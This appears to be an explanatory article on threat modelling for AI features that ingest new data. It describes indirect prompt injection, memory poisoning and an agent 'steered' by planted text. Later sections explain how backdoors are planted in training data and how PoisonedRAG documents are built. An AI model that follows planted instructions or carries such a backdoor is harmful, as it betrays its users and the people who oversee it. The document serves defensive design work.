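# Adversary-first threat modelling for AI systems that ingest new data

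## Threat models and the data an AI system takes in

A threat model is a written account of what a system must protect, from whom, where attacks can enter and what its builders do about them. Software companies have written threat models since about 1999, ideally before building the system, when the design is still easy to change. Threat models for AI systems also cover a new subject, the ingestion feature, which is any change that lets an AI system read data it did not read before, either when answering or in training. For example, a support assistant gains an ingestion feature when it starts to read customers' emails. Even if the model and the servers stay the same, everyone who knows the support address can now send text to the model, and so has a way to influence what it does.

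### Four questions

In most modern threat modelling, a team answers four questions in order. It starts with "What are we working on?" and moves on to "What can go wrong?" The team then decides what to do about each problem, and it ends by asking "Did we do a good job?" Adam Shostack, a consultant who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft, worked out the wording between 2006 and 2014. The questions require no technical knowledge, and Shostack (2024) notes in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* that people can apply them to crossing a busy street.

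Suppose the owners of a block of flats want to turn a ground-floor store room into a parcel room and give couriers a door code. They can sketch what they are working on: the street door, the lobby, the parcel room, the stairs to the flats, and who holds which code. They don't need to analyse the roof. Shostack prefers "working on" to "building" because "building" implies that a team must analyse the whole structure, including the finished parts, which are the hardest to change.

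Couriers change jobs and share codes, so a stranger may walk in and take parcels. Worse, the couriers' code may also open the door to the stairs.

Shostack deliberately avoided asking how to fix each problem, because fixing it is only one option. The owners can reduce the risk by putting a different code on the stairs, or remove it by placing lockers outside so that couriers never enter. They can pass the cost of theft to an insurer, or accept the risk and write down why. Sometimes the most useful result is a decision not to do something. Shostack's example is a sign-up process that collects pictures of identity documents, which the company must then guard although it never uses them again.

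To check whether they did a good job, the owners can try the couriers' code on the stairs door and count missing parcels after three months. Fifteen practitioners, including Shostack, softened this last question to "a good enough job" in the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a 2020 statement of shared principles. Shostack grants that the softer wording helps beginners judge their first attempt, but thinks it draws attention away from long-term results, such as whether hired testers find fewer serious flaws over the years.

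The questions leave the choice of technique open. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, sorts the techniques collected in its *Threat Modeling Project* by the question each one helps to answer.

### Adversaries, assets and boundaries

An adversary is a person or group who would misuse the system. A useful description covers the adversary's access, abilities, knowledge and goal. For example, a former courier might still have the code, be able to carry a large box without attracting notice, know the delivery hours and want goods to resell. An asset is anything whose loss, exposure or corruption would do harm, such as parcels and the information on their labels. An AI system's assets go beyond databases and passwords. Microsoft's guidance on threat modelling for AI includes users' trust in the output and the integrity of any actions the system takes.

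Engineers usually draw the system as a data-flow diagram, a picture in which arrows show data moving between parts. Microsoft's *Data-flow diagram elements* lists five elements:

- a process, which receives data and changes or redirects it;
- a data store, which holds data temporarily or permanently;
- an external entity, such as a user or another company's service, outside the team's direct control;
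- a data flow, the movement of data between any of these;
- a trust boundary, where data passes from one trust zone to another.

The amount of detail in a diagram affects which threats an engineer can deduce from it. GitLab's *Threat Modeling HowTo*, the code-hosting company's guide for its staff, gives two correct diagrams of the same feature. The first has a single arrow from a customer's machines to "GitLab", so an engineer can deduce few detailed threats from it. The second separates the services on GitLab's side that handle the traffic.

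A trust zone is a group of components in which access to one gives access to the others. Under the test in *Continuous TRAIL* (2025), by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, a new component belongs in an existing zone if someone who got into another component there would also get into the new one. For example, a lobby and a parcel room that open with the same code form one zone, even if the floor plan shows them as separate.

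The line between two zones is a trust boundary, where a security check is in force or should be. Trail of Bits (2025) draws a boundary wherever a control guards a connection or the requirements call for one, so a door to the stairs that should be locked is a trust boundary even when it is unlocked.

To work out what can go wrong, many teams use a checklist called STRIDE, named after the initials of six classes of threat. It comes from *The Threats To Our Products*, a 1999 Microsoft memo that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg wrote for product teams to use during design. The meanings below follow Microsoft's current documentation and GitLab's shorter wording, and the examples use the parcel room again.

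| Threat class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone or something else | A thief arrives in a courier's jacket |
| Tampering | Changing data or code without permission | Someone swaps two address labels |
| Repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can prove | A tenant denies collecting a parcel, and no one kept a signature |
| Information disclosure | Exposing information to people with no right to it | Labels show visitors who lives in which flat |
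| Denial of service | Making the system slow or unavailable to its proper users | Someone glues the lock |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers beyond those granted | The couriers' code opens the stairs |

GitLab uses the STRIDE classes as prompts and does not follow the method formally. It warns that a team can easily list so many obscure threats that it loses sight of the likely and damaging ones.

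### How an AI system takes in new data

Data can reach a language model through more than a chat box. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, divides them between the training stage and the deployment stage, and data can be divided the same way. Training data changes the model itself, while new data in deployment enters the model's context, the text available to it while it produces an answer.

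Much of the data an AI system takes in is untrusted content, meaning that someone outside the system owner's control can write or alter it. The table lists the usual routes by which data arrives. The durations are for typical designs, and a particular product may differ.

| Route | Who can write to it | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval from a document store | Anyone who can add or edit documents, sometimes including customers | Many sessions, while the document stays in the store |
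| Live web pages | The site's owner and anyone who can post there | One answer |
| Email and ticket connectors | Anyone who knows the address or can open a ticket | One answer, and again if the system rereads the message |
| File uploads | The file's writer, often not the person who uploads it | One answer, or the rest of the conversation |
| Tool results | Whoever runs the outside service or supplies the records it returns | One answer, including every later step towards it |
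| Saved memory | The user, and sometimes the writer of material the assistant reads | Many sessions, until someone deletes the entry |
| Training and feedback data | People who publish on scraped sites, data suppliers, and users who submit examples or ratings | The life of the model |

In retrieval, a program searches a store for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the context along with the question. A planted passage therefore has no effect on most answers, but as long as it stays in the store, it can affect any number of answers for any number of users.

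Tool results matter most for agents, which are AI models that can act through tools such as search, email or code execution. NIST describes a loop in which the model's output selects an action, the result goes back into the context, and the model continues from there. A sentence in the first search result can therefore affect the fifth action.

Saved memory, which is easy to mistake for training, stores preferences, facts and instructions from earlier conversations for an assistant to use in later ones. The entries belong to one user and do not train the wider model, as Windows Central's *Microsoft warns attackers can secretly manipulate AI recommendations* explains. However, people other than the user can also create entries. Microsoft (2026) describes web links that pre-fill an assistant's prompt with text telling it to remember something, so that one click can create an entry. Documents,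 emails and web pages can carry the same kind of text, according to Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you*. The rows of the table are therefore not independent. A web page normally affects one answer, but if the assistant can save what it reads, the page may affect every later session.

Training data lasts longest, and the people who can write to it are the hardest to list. Developers commonly scrape large public sources, and they also train on human examples and ratings. In *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), security engineers at Microsoft, included training data stores in the threat model and told teams to assume that both the data and its provider were compromised. Their review questions include who can contribute to each dataset and whether the team trains on input from users. They also ask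 whether the team could isolate bad data and retrain, or return to an earlier version of the model, because deleting a record from the dataset doesn't change a model already trained on it.

Two systems can share a model design and still differ greatly in exposure, depending on what happens to the data before training. The Shostack + Friends Blog's *Five Threat Model Diagrams for Machine Learning* illustrates this with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that took in racist material from Twitter. Shostack doubts that his sketch shows the exact path the material took, but he wants the reader to notice that it has no process for checking data quality.

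### Instructions and data in one stream

Ordinary software also takes in data from strangers. Anyone can type into a web shop's search box. If the shop's software pastes that text straight into a database command, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL, the database language, and have the database run it. This is called SQL injection, and parameterised queries reliably prevent it. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately, so the database treats the text as data and never runs it as a command.

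Language models have no parser that separates commands from content before processing them. The application joins the developer's instructions, the user's question and any retrieved material into one sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and the model predicts what comes next from all of it. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that inside the model there is "only ever 'next token'". The problem extends to images and audio, because models that accept them interpret them jointly with the text.

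Developers label parts of the input, for example as system instructions or a user's message, and train models to give some labels priority. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) describes these labels as conventions. Training makes a model more likely to follow them but doesn't build any separation into its architecture. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly rates delimiters and written warnings as useful engineering practice, but not as a hard security boundary.

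*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) formally defines the separation between instructions and data in a model, and offers an approximate measure of it that needs no access to the model's internals. As *ASIDE* (2025) describes it, the test uses 9,160 pairs, each made up of an instruction and some data. The tester inserts an unrelated instruction, called the probe, into either the instruction or the data and compares the outputs. A model scores well if it carries out probes in the instruction and ignores those in the data. Language models pass this test only to a degree, unlike a database given a parameterised query, which would pass by design.

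Researchers are still trying to improve the separation between instructions and data. *ASIDE* tries to build it into the model's architecture, while *LTBD* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and trains four special markers to separate the trusted instruction from outside data. David C doubts that any such method will close the gap as completely as parameterised queries did for SQL. It is safest for a team planning a feature now to assume that text from any route in the table may act as an instruction.

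Indirect prompt injection occurs when a model reads content containing hidden instructions and follows them as if its user had given them. In David C's example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate, who never had access to the recruiter's system. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the chat. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and *Not what you've signed up for* used "indirect prompt injection" in its full title in February 2023.

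Data poisoning means planting data in a training set or a searchable store so that the model later behaves as the adversary wants. The planted data need not contain instructions. For example, a false help page stating that customers have a year to claim refunds is enough if the assistant retrieves it and relies on it. Marshall and colleagues distinguish two kinds of poisoning of training data: targeted poisoning, which aims to make the model wrong about particular cases, and indiscriminate poisoning, which spoils the whole dataset.

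### What "adversary-first" means

"Adversary-first threat modelling" describes an order of work, though no standard uses the name. Some practitioners prefer to begin with assets or with the system's design. The team starts with a rough sketch of the proposed feature and marks each route by which new data would enter. Beside each route, it writes down who could put something there. For the support assistant, the first entry would be "anyone who can send us an email". The team then asks what that person might want and how the system could help them get it. These questions appear in Microsoft's guidance, for example. The team decides where the checks go and what they must guarantee only after these steps, and it does all of this before anyone builds the feature.

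## Identifying the adversary before the feature is built

Suppose a travel company wants its booking assistant to read hotel listings and guest reviews so it can answer questions such as whether a room is quiet. The assistant can already look up a customer's past trips and make bookings. Nobody has written code for the new feature yet. Security generally costs less the earlier a team deals with it, according to NIST advice quoted in University of Wisconsin course notes.

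### Listing the writers

The team begins by listing everyone who can put text, pictures or files into the new source. Hotel staff write the listings and guests write the reviews, but other people can also get text into both. A marketing agency may edit a listing on a hotel's behalf. Some hotels use software that copies one description to many travel sites, so an employee of the software company could change the text. A rival can pay guests for bad reviews, and a thief who steals a hotel manager's password can post anything the manager can.

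For each field in a listing, the team should find out who wrote it and who could have changed it since. Naming the partner database that supplied the listing is an incomplete answer, because people put the text into the database. The answers can differ between fields on the same page. A tourist board may supply a hotel's star rating, while the hotel can enter any text it likes in the directions box.

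Most of these people have no account on the company's internal systems and can't see what customers ask, so a team may be tempted to leave them out. That would be a mistake. Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), in *Threat Modeling for AI*, use the word "contribute" for the ability to add data to something without being able to read it. They identify this ability as the one that makes prompt injection possible, along with some poisoning attacks. The three researchers, who work at Intel, distinguish four degrees of control over data, and a team can use them to record what each writer can do:

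- **Make arbitrary changes.** A hotel manager can rewrite the whole of the hotel's own listing.
- **Make limited changes.** A translator can alter the wording, but only in ways that the hotel won't notice when it checks the text.
- **Influence.** Guests can't edit the summary at the top of a listing, but their ratings affect what it says.
- **Contribute.** A guest can add a review without seeing the customer's question or anything else the model will read with it.

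Someone who controls part of an input usually has weaker control over the whole. A guest chooses every word of a review, and the application later places that review in the same context as a stranger's question. The guest has then contributed to an input they never saw. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues give the example of an adversary who rewrites the description of a software tool, which the application joins to a user's prompt.

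### Describing each adversary

After listing the writers, the team considers which of them might misuse the system and describes each one by access, abilities, knowledge, goal and budget. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), uses a similar scheme that covers attackers' goals, capabilities and knowledge. The document is voluntary guidance, mainly for people who design, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems.

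Goals are often the hardest part to fill in, but the taxonomy's broad categories of attack can suggest some. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* lists four: evasion, poisoning, privacy and abuse. In an evasion attack, someone crafts an input that the model gets wrong, such as a photograph altered so that the assistant reports a sea view. A poisoning attack might fill the review store with false praise. A privacy attack might extract a customer's past trips, and an abuse attack might repurpose the assistant, for example to send customers to a fake payment page.

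Splitting capabilities into access and abilities is useful because an ingestion feature changes only access. When the travel company launches its feature, every hotel manager gains a way to put content into the model's context, but their programming skills stay the same.

An attacker's knowledge is easy to underestimate. A hotel manager can use the assistant as a customer, ask it to recommend a hotel, edit their own listing and ask again. They can repeat this for several weeks without knowing which model the company uses. Researchers call this a black-box attack because the attacker sees only inputs and outputs.

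Budget covers time as well as money. It affects how many reviews someone can buy, for example, or how many stolen passwords. Three entries for the travel company might look like this:

| Adversary | Access | Abilities | Knowledge | Goal | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel manager | Edits one listing | Writes well, can copy a trick from a web forum | Can test the assistant as a customer | More bookings than rival hotels | A few hours a week |
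| Thief with stolen hotel accounts | Edits several listings | Has run fraudulent websites before | Can test the assistant, and knows how hotels take payments | Card details | Several thousand dollars |
| Guest with a grudge | One review per stay | No technical skill | Knows only that an assistant reads reviews | Fewer bookings for one hotel | One evening |

These descriptions are separate because they lead to different designs. Allowing only one review per stay restrains the guest considerably but doesn't restrain the manager at all. Preventing the assistant from displaying links from listings forces the thief to find another way to reach customers, but doesn't affect the manager.

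Ready-made lists can help the team work out who might have access. In *Helpful Tools*, Shostack (2014) suggests common answers such as the internet provider and someone with user-level, administrator or physical access to a machine. For an ingestion feature, the team should also consider a person who has no access to the machine but whose words will still reach the model.

### Unwelcome personas

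Product designers often write personas, short portraits of imagined users. A persona non grata is a portrait of someone who would misuse the product. Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling*, from Shostack's consultancy, bases it on the person's motivation, skills and goals. The travel company might write:

> Marta manages a forty-room hotel that lost bookings last year, and she writes its listing herself. She can't program, but she has read that hidden text can sway AI assistants, and she wants them to recommend her hotel first. She would not do anything that might get the hotel removed from the site.

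A rule against hidden text, with removal as the penalty, would probably deter Marta, but it wouldn't deter the thief, who is using somebody else's account. A table entry reading "malicious hotel" would have hidden that difference, which matters for the design.

Teams that find it hard to invent adversaries can use Security Cards, a deck of 42 cards covering adversaries' motivations, resources and methods, and the effects on the people they harm. A method from Carnegie Mellon University combines the cards with personas, and its users discard unlikely or unrealistic personas before they assess risk. Shostack + Associates points out that the method has no final step for checking the work, which is a worry if the team has discarded the wrong persona. In the 2008 magazine column *Reinvigorate your Threat Modeling Process*, Shostack recommends that anyone who starts from attackers write out a small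 standard set of "anti-personas". A standard set also makes it easier to compare threat models across features.

### Leaving adversaries out

No feature can withstand every adversary, so the team also records which ones it has excluded and why. The travel company might exclude its own database administrators because they can already alter bookings without the assistant and the company supervises them in other ways. It might also exclude an intelligence service that has broken into the model's supplier, because the feature's design could not stop it.

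A colleague can check reasons like these. One who knows that nobody supervises the administrators can say so, and the team can put the administrators back on the list. "Nobody would bother" is much harder to check, and low likelihood is a poor reason to leave an adversary off the list when the system is large. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, published in February 2026, notes that a behaviour that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a product used worldwide.

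### Checking the list against real attacks

A team's idea of what Marta can do may be out of date. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It groups attacks by tactic (what the adversary is trying to achieve at a given stage) and technique (how they try to achieve it), and includes case studies.

To use it for Marta, the team looks for techniques that require only the ability to publish text. One candidate is AI agent context poisoning, in which an adversary manipulates the context of an agent's model to influence its answers or actions. Zenity, a security company, worked with MITRE on this and 13 other agent-related additions. The team then reads the case studies and corrects Marta's entry. If people without technical training have already carried out similar attacks, the team can't count on her inability to program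 to stop her.

MITRE ATLAS has graded the strength of the evidence for its techniques since September 2025. Its *Updates* (2025) define a "feasible" technique as one that has worked in a research or academic setting, and the next grade is "demonstrated". Feasible techniques are still worth listing, but a team shouldn't tell managers that criminals are using them.

ATLAS is large and growing quickly. It had 66 techniques and 33 case studies in September 2025, and Vectra AI counted 84 techniques and 42 case studies that November. MITRE's *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026) credits a single project with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques. In *PHANTOM-B*, Shostack (2026) rates ATLAS as very detailed but also hard to learn and use. He is comparing it with his own checklist, though anyone who has tried to use the catalogue will probably agree. He also finds that ATLAS seems to focus more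 on people who call or operate a language model than on people who train one, so a team worried about its training data may need another resource.

### Adversaries, assets or software first

All of this assumes that the adversary is a good place to start, and many practitioners disagree. Microsoft's older guide for web applications, *Threat Modeling*, put "Identify Assets" first and drawing the architecture second. By 2008, Shostack, who was then responsible for threat modelling in Microsoft's secure development process, was telling engineers to start from their software's design.

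Shostack argues against starting from attackers in *Think Like An Attacker?* (2008), on the Shostack + Friends Blog. Most people, he says, don't know what matters to an attacker or how an attacker spends the day. He compares the advice to telling someone to think like a professional chef, which doesn't teach them how to plan a menu or cook a hundred dinners in an hour, and few people already know. Engineers do know their own software, so they can draw it and work through the drawing. In the magazine column, Shostack accepts that thinking about attackers works well against a foreign army with a known doctrine and slow weapons programmes. He thinks it works less well against a loose group of anonymous hackers, and he doubts that people can learn it as a repeatable process.

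Adam Shostack has continued to favour starting a threat model from the software. *Strategies for Threat Modeling*, a chapter of his 2014 book, calls a focus on software "usually the most appropriate strategy". In May 2026, in *Claude Opus 4.7 and Threat Modeling* on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he criticised a chatbot's threat model because it opened with assets and likely attackers. Its list of assets mixed up things worth stealing, ways of attacking and the consequences of an attack, so a developer would have struggled to act on it. *A Guide to Threat Modelling for Developers* also recommends starting from the technology, because it considers attackers, such as hacker groups and disillusioned employees, too varied and unpredictable.

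John Kelsey, a former security consultant, replied in a comment under the 2008 post that designers usually like their systems and spend their time on reasons why attacks are impossible. He had often found major problems just by sitting with designers and asking why he couldn't do some particular thing. By the second or third question, an attack would become apparent from their own description. They had known everything necessary to find it but hadn't been looking. Kelsey also conceded a good deal to Shostack. He suspected that the attacker's mindset was a talent that training could develop but not create, and he admitted to having no data.

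Both men argued from experience, without measurements. Their disagreement matters less for ingestion features than for software in general, because a developer can check the permission settings to see who can edit a field, without imagining anybody's state of mind. Shostack's objection is stronger for the later columns of the table, because a developer may well misjudge what a thief would do with a hotel listing. The case studies in ATLAS are useful for those columns.

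Other practitioners prefer to start from assets. Microsoft's 2026 guidance, in a section headed "Start with assets, not attacks", argues that teams tend to under-protect abstract assets such as users' trust, although failures there do the most lasting damage. A team that lists its assets also has to decide what the system must never do. The guidance covers the adversary too, and the first of its three steps for getting started is to map where untrusted data enters. It is therefore less opposed to an adversary-first order than the heading suggests.

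Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues make a more technical argument for focusing on assets. When a team works from a catalogue of attacks such as ATLAS, it maps each step of an attack onto its product and looks for weaknesses that would allow that step. It has to repeat this for each attack. It also needs to see inside every part of the system, which it usually can't do with a model or dataset from another company.

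They propose examining the product once. The team lists its AI assets, such as inputs, datasets and model parameters, and records what control an adversary could gain over each. For parts that came from outside, it also records what it assumes about their safety and why. Separately, someone describes each known attack by the minimum control an adversary needs to carry it out. The team then compares these descriptions with its record of the product. When a new attack appears, the team only has to add a description of that attack and compare it with the existing record.

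Their example is an attack on a filter that blocks offensive advertisements. The adversary slips images with a faint pattern, labelled as harmless, into the filter's training data, so that the filter learns to pass anything with that pattern. The adversary must be able both to contribute to the training data and to make limited changes to the images submitted later. An adversary who has poisoned the training data still fails if he can't afford to buy advertising space.

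That last condition concerns the adversary's budget, so a list of assets wouldn't include it. In the method itself, defenders consider different types of adversary, such as insiders and remote attackers, when they work out how much control each could gain. The method's main advantage is that the analysis can be reused, which matters much more to a company with many products than to a team adding one data source.

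Each starting point leaves something easy to overlook:

| Starting point | What the travel company writes down first | What it might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Adversaries | Hotel staff, guests, agencies, thieves | Harm that nobody intends, and attacks by people whose methods the team doesn't understand |
| Assets | Trip histories, the power to book, customers' trust | The guest reviewer, who has no access to any of them |
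| Software | The assistant, the listings database, the booking service | The authors of the text in the database, because the database belongs to the company and looks safe |

The software row shows why it helps to ask early who can write to a new data source. The travel company's listings database has existed for years. Connecting the assistant to it adds no assets and only one arrow to the diagram, between two components that the company owns. More importantly, the connection lets thousands of hotel employees and guests put text in front of a model that makes bookings.

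Shostack's 2008 column describes a similar case from before language models. A program whose settings an administrator used to type in begins to fetch them over the network from a directory service. He advises the team to validate the settings carefully because they now arrive by a different route. A careful software-first team can therefore reach the same question if it asks what supplies the data at each arrow in its diagram.

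For a single ingestion feature, the orders may differ in practice by half an hour. The team needs a rough sketch either way, because it can't list who can write to a source it hasn't identified. For a whole new product, with dozens of components and no particular data source in question, Shostack's order is probably better.

### The adversaries in Apache Magpie's threat model

Apache Magpie is a set of written instructions and small programs that help open-source maintainers. Maintainers run it on their own computers inside an agent program such as Claude Code. Magpie reads incoming mail, issues and proposed code changes, then drafts replies and fixes for maintainers to approve. Some of that mail reports security flaws that the project hasn't yet announced, which maintainers discuss in a private tracker. Anyone can send a report, so the problem this section describes is severe for Magpie.

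The Apache Magpie threat model (2026), which carries a maintainers' review dated November 2026, lists eight adversaries. The first five come from an earlier model that covered only Magpie's security work, and the project added the other three when it extended the model to the whole framework.

| Adversary | What it can do | The danger |
|---|---|---|
| P1, malicious reporter | Write any message, headers and attachments, but not read the tracker | The agent leaks other reports, dismisses a real flaw or runs hostile code |
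| P2, hostile public contributor | Read and comment on public code changes | He or she works out an unannounced flaw from clues the agent lets slip |
| P3, compromised dependency | Run code with the same privileges as the agent's host program | Theft of tracker contents and passwords |
| P4, network-layer adversary | Block connections, or try to alter traffic | The agent acts on false records |
| P5, negligent insider | Read the whole tracker and loosen the agent's restrictions | Accidental disclosure |
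| P6, steered agent | Write any command, and any file its sandbox allows | The agent carries out instructions from something it has read |
| P7, hostile repository | Contain any file, including files that look like Magpie's settings | A maintainer who merely opens it installs an attacker's code |
| P8, compromised distribution source | Slip an unreviewed change into Magpie or an add-on | Hostile instructions reach the people who install it |

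The steered agent is Magpie's own model after somebody else's text has misled it. It is an unusual adversary because it isn't a person, and it would ordinarily be seen as a malicious reporter's tool. Listing it separately means the designers don't have to guess which wording would mislead the model, or who would write it. They assume that the model may produce the worst possible command and work out what would happen next. This partly meets Shostack's objection, since it requires knowledge of the software and almost none of attackers.

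An entry for the steered agent can't replace the human entries. P1 and P2 both want secrets from the tracker, but P1 sends text in, while P2 may only read what the agent publishes. A team that considered only the steered agent could easily miss P2, because the agent might reveal a flaw while following its proper instructions. Magpie's list of dangers includes, for example, a fix whose public title contains the word "vulnerability" before the project has announced anything.

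Magpie's maintainers kept the adversary P8 in the model because the project's rules require automated checks on changes to its main code but don't yet require a second person to approve those changes. Many threat models describe only outsiders, so it is useful to see one in which the maintainers admit a weakness in how they work.

Magpie's model also states which capabilities it excludes:

- a malicious operator, meaning the maintainer who runs Magpie;
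- an attacker who can already run code under the operator's account, outside the agent;
- a malicious supplier of the model or of the agent program;
- an attacker who can break the standard encryption of web traffic.

Magpie could do little against a hostile operator, who owns the computer and approves every change. The threat model excludes physical access to the computer, which is left to the maintainer's precautions, and the model supplier's infrastructure, which is left to the supplier's own threat model. The excluded risks remain, so a project that distrusts its model supplier would have to address that one itself.

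The security part of the model holds only if the maintainer who reviews the agent's work is competent and acts in good faith, an assumption that deserves more suspicion than the encryption. Apache Magpie acknowledges that a maintainer who approves everything without reading it has in effect switched on a fully automatic mode, which the project deliberately hasn't built. Even well-meaning people do this when they are tired.

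Magpie's security section covers trust boundaries first, then adversaries, then assets, so it isn't strictly adversary-first. It lists which adversaries want each asset, and the final threat list gives an adversary and a boundary for every threat. These cross-references are probably more useful than the order, because they expose any asset that no adversary wants and any adversary with no boundary to cross, and someone then has to explain the gap.

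### Harm without an adversary

In a 2019 review, a guest truthfully writes that a hotel has a heated pool. The hotel closes the pool in 2024. The assistant later reads the review, tells a family that the hotel has a pool, and books them a week there. Nobody meant any harm, so a team that works only from a list of adversaries has no entry for this failure.

Microsoft says that threat modelling for AI must cover accidental misuse as well as deliberate attacks. Its guidance describes users who mistake a model's output for expert judgement, apply its answers in settings the designers didn't intend, or accept errors because the product makes them hard to spot. Models also perform unevenly across languages and dialects, so an assistant might misread an honest listing in a language that was scarce in its training data.

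Shostack's PHANTOM-B checklist, published in July 2026, covers similar ground. The name is formed from the initials of eight prompts for finding threats in the parts of a system that use a language model. Prompt injection requires an adversary, but hallucination, over-reliance, bias and treating a chatbot as a person do not. Under training data, the team considers both accidental and deliberate quality problems. A team building an ingestion feature can do the same for each person on its list of writers, noting what would happen if that person were hostile and what would happen if they were honest but wrong.

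Magpie handles part of the problem by counting the negligent insider as an adversary. This person has full access and no hostile goal, but might paste a confidential report into a public page. Magpie's outer checks also treat an injected instruction and an honest mistake the same way, because a command that would publish a secret is equally damaging in either case.

That works when the harm comes from an action that a program can block. It doesn't help with the pool, because the assistant took no forbidden action and the review contains nothing suspicious. The travel company would need a different measure, such as giving the assistant the date of each review and having it check facilities against the hotel's current listing. Marta writes that listing, so this check would protect the family from an old review but also give her more influence over the answer.

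## What an adversary can do through each data source

Once the travel company knows who can write to a source, it needs to know what they could achieve by doing so. A sentence from Marta's listing could end up in a training set, among billions of others, or in the context of an assistant that is about to book a room. Where it ends up affects how much text she has to write, how long the effect lasts and whether she has to guess what customers will ask.

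### Training data

Someone who wants to poison training data publishes text where developers are likely to collect it. They need no account with the developer. A common aim is to create a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. The developer's tests probably won't include the trigger, so a model with a backdoor can pass them.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) argues that an outside attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia. That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a public dataset for training language models.

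Earlier studies usually measured poisoned text as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look fairly safe. A larger model trains on more text, so an attacker who needs a fixed share has to write more of it. A 2024 experiment let the attacker control 0.1% of the training data. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

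In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) kept the number of poisoned documents fixed instead. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found efficient. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much data. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data and ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

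Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. If the attack worked, the model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. To detect this, the researchers measured perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. They counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack.

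The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, but worked about equally well on both.

The same pattern appeared when the researchers taught a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

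Few companies train a model from scratch, so the fine-tuning experiments are more relevant to most teams. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. An attacker would still need to get examples into the fine-tuning set, perhaps by infiltrating one of the outside contractors from whom developers often buy such data. Researchers have studied this much less than the poisoning of public web pages.

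Gibberish is only a nuisance, and the study doesn't show whether more complex behaviour, such as leaking a customer's records in certain circumstances, would require more documents. The largest model was also small by the standards of 2026. The most important limit is that Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. They describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. In their own language-switching test, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

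The number of documents needed to corrupt a model may therefore differ from 250, but a team still can't dismiss poisoning just because outsiders supply only a tiny share of its data. If the travel company fine-tunes a model on guest reviews, a rival hotel could buy 250 of them.

### Retrieval stores

An attacker who plants a false passage in a retrieval store needs the search program to retrieve the passage and the model to then base its answer on it.

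The search program converts the question *q* and each document *d* into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then scores each document by how similar its list is to the question's, using s(q, d) = sim(f(q), g(d)), where f and g are the conversions and sim measures similarity. The *k* highest-scoring documents go to the model. According to *TRIS* (2026), the model treats these documents as reliable by default.

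Suppose the thief from the last section wants to send customers who ask how to pay a deposit to a fake payment page. The thief needs one review that both repeats the customers' question and names the page. Repeating the question will probably make the review score well. Without it, the review may score lower than the company's own help articles, in which case the model never reads it. The review also has to name the page, or the model will have nothing to pass on to customers.

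PoisonedRAG, an attack that Zou and colleagues published in 2024, builds each document from one part that gets it retrieved and another that changes the answer. An attacker who knows nothing about the search program can repeat the expected question in the first part, which makes the document closely resemble the question. An attacker who has the program's parameters can calculate a better wording. According to *TRIS*, five planted documents per question were enough for the attack to succeed more than 90% of the time.

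The stores in these tests were large. *Divide and Doubt* (2026), which follows the PoisonedRAG set-up, uses one collection of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages and another of 5,233,329. Five passages are less than 0.0002% of the smaller one. A tiny share can be enough for an attack to work, as with training data, but here the reason is that the search program discards almost everything else in the store, so the planted passages compete only with the few others that resemble the question.

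The 90% figure for PoisonedRAG applies only to questions the attacker chose in advance. The attack doesn't make a store unreliable in general, and an attacker who guesses the wrong questions achieves nothing. But a travel company's customers keep asking about deposits, cancellations and breakfast, so their questions aren't hard to guess.

A reviewer might notice a document that opens by repeating a customer's question, but later attacks are harder to spot. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists some that use natural-sounding text and others, such as HijackRAG, in which the planted passage is also meant to override the model's instructions. The survey sorts attacks by whether they aim to corrupt answers, stop the system from answering or expose private information. *ToxicRAG* (2026) studies "single-shot" poisoning, so a defence that relies on spotting several similar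 documents may not be enough.

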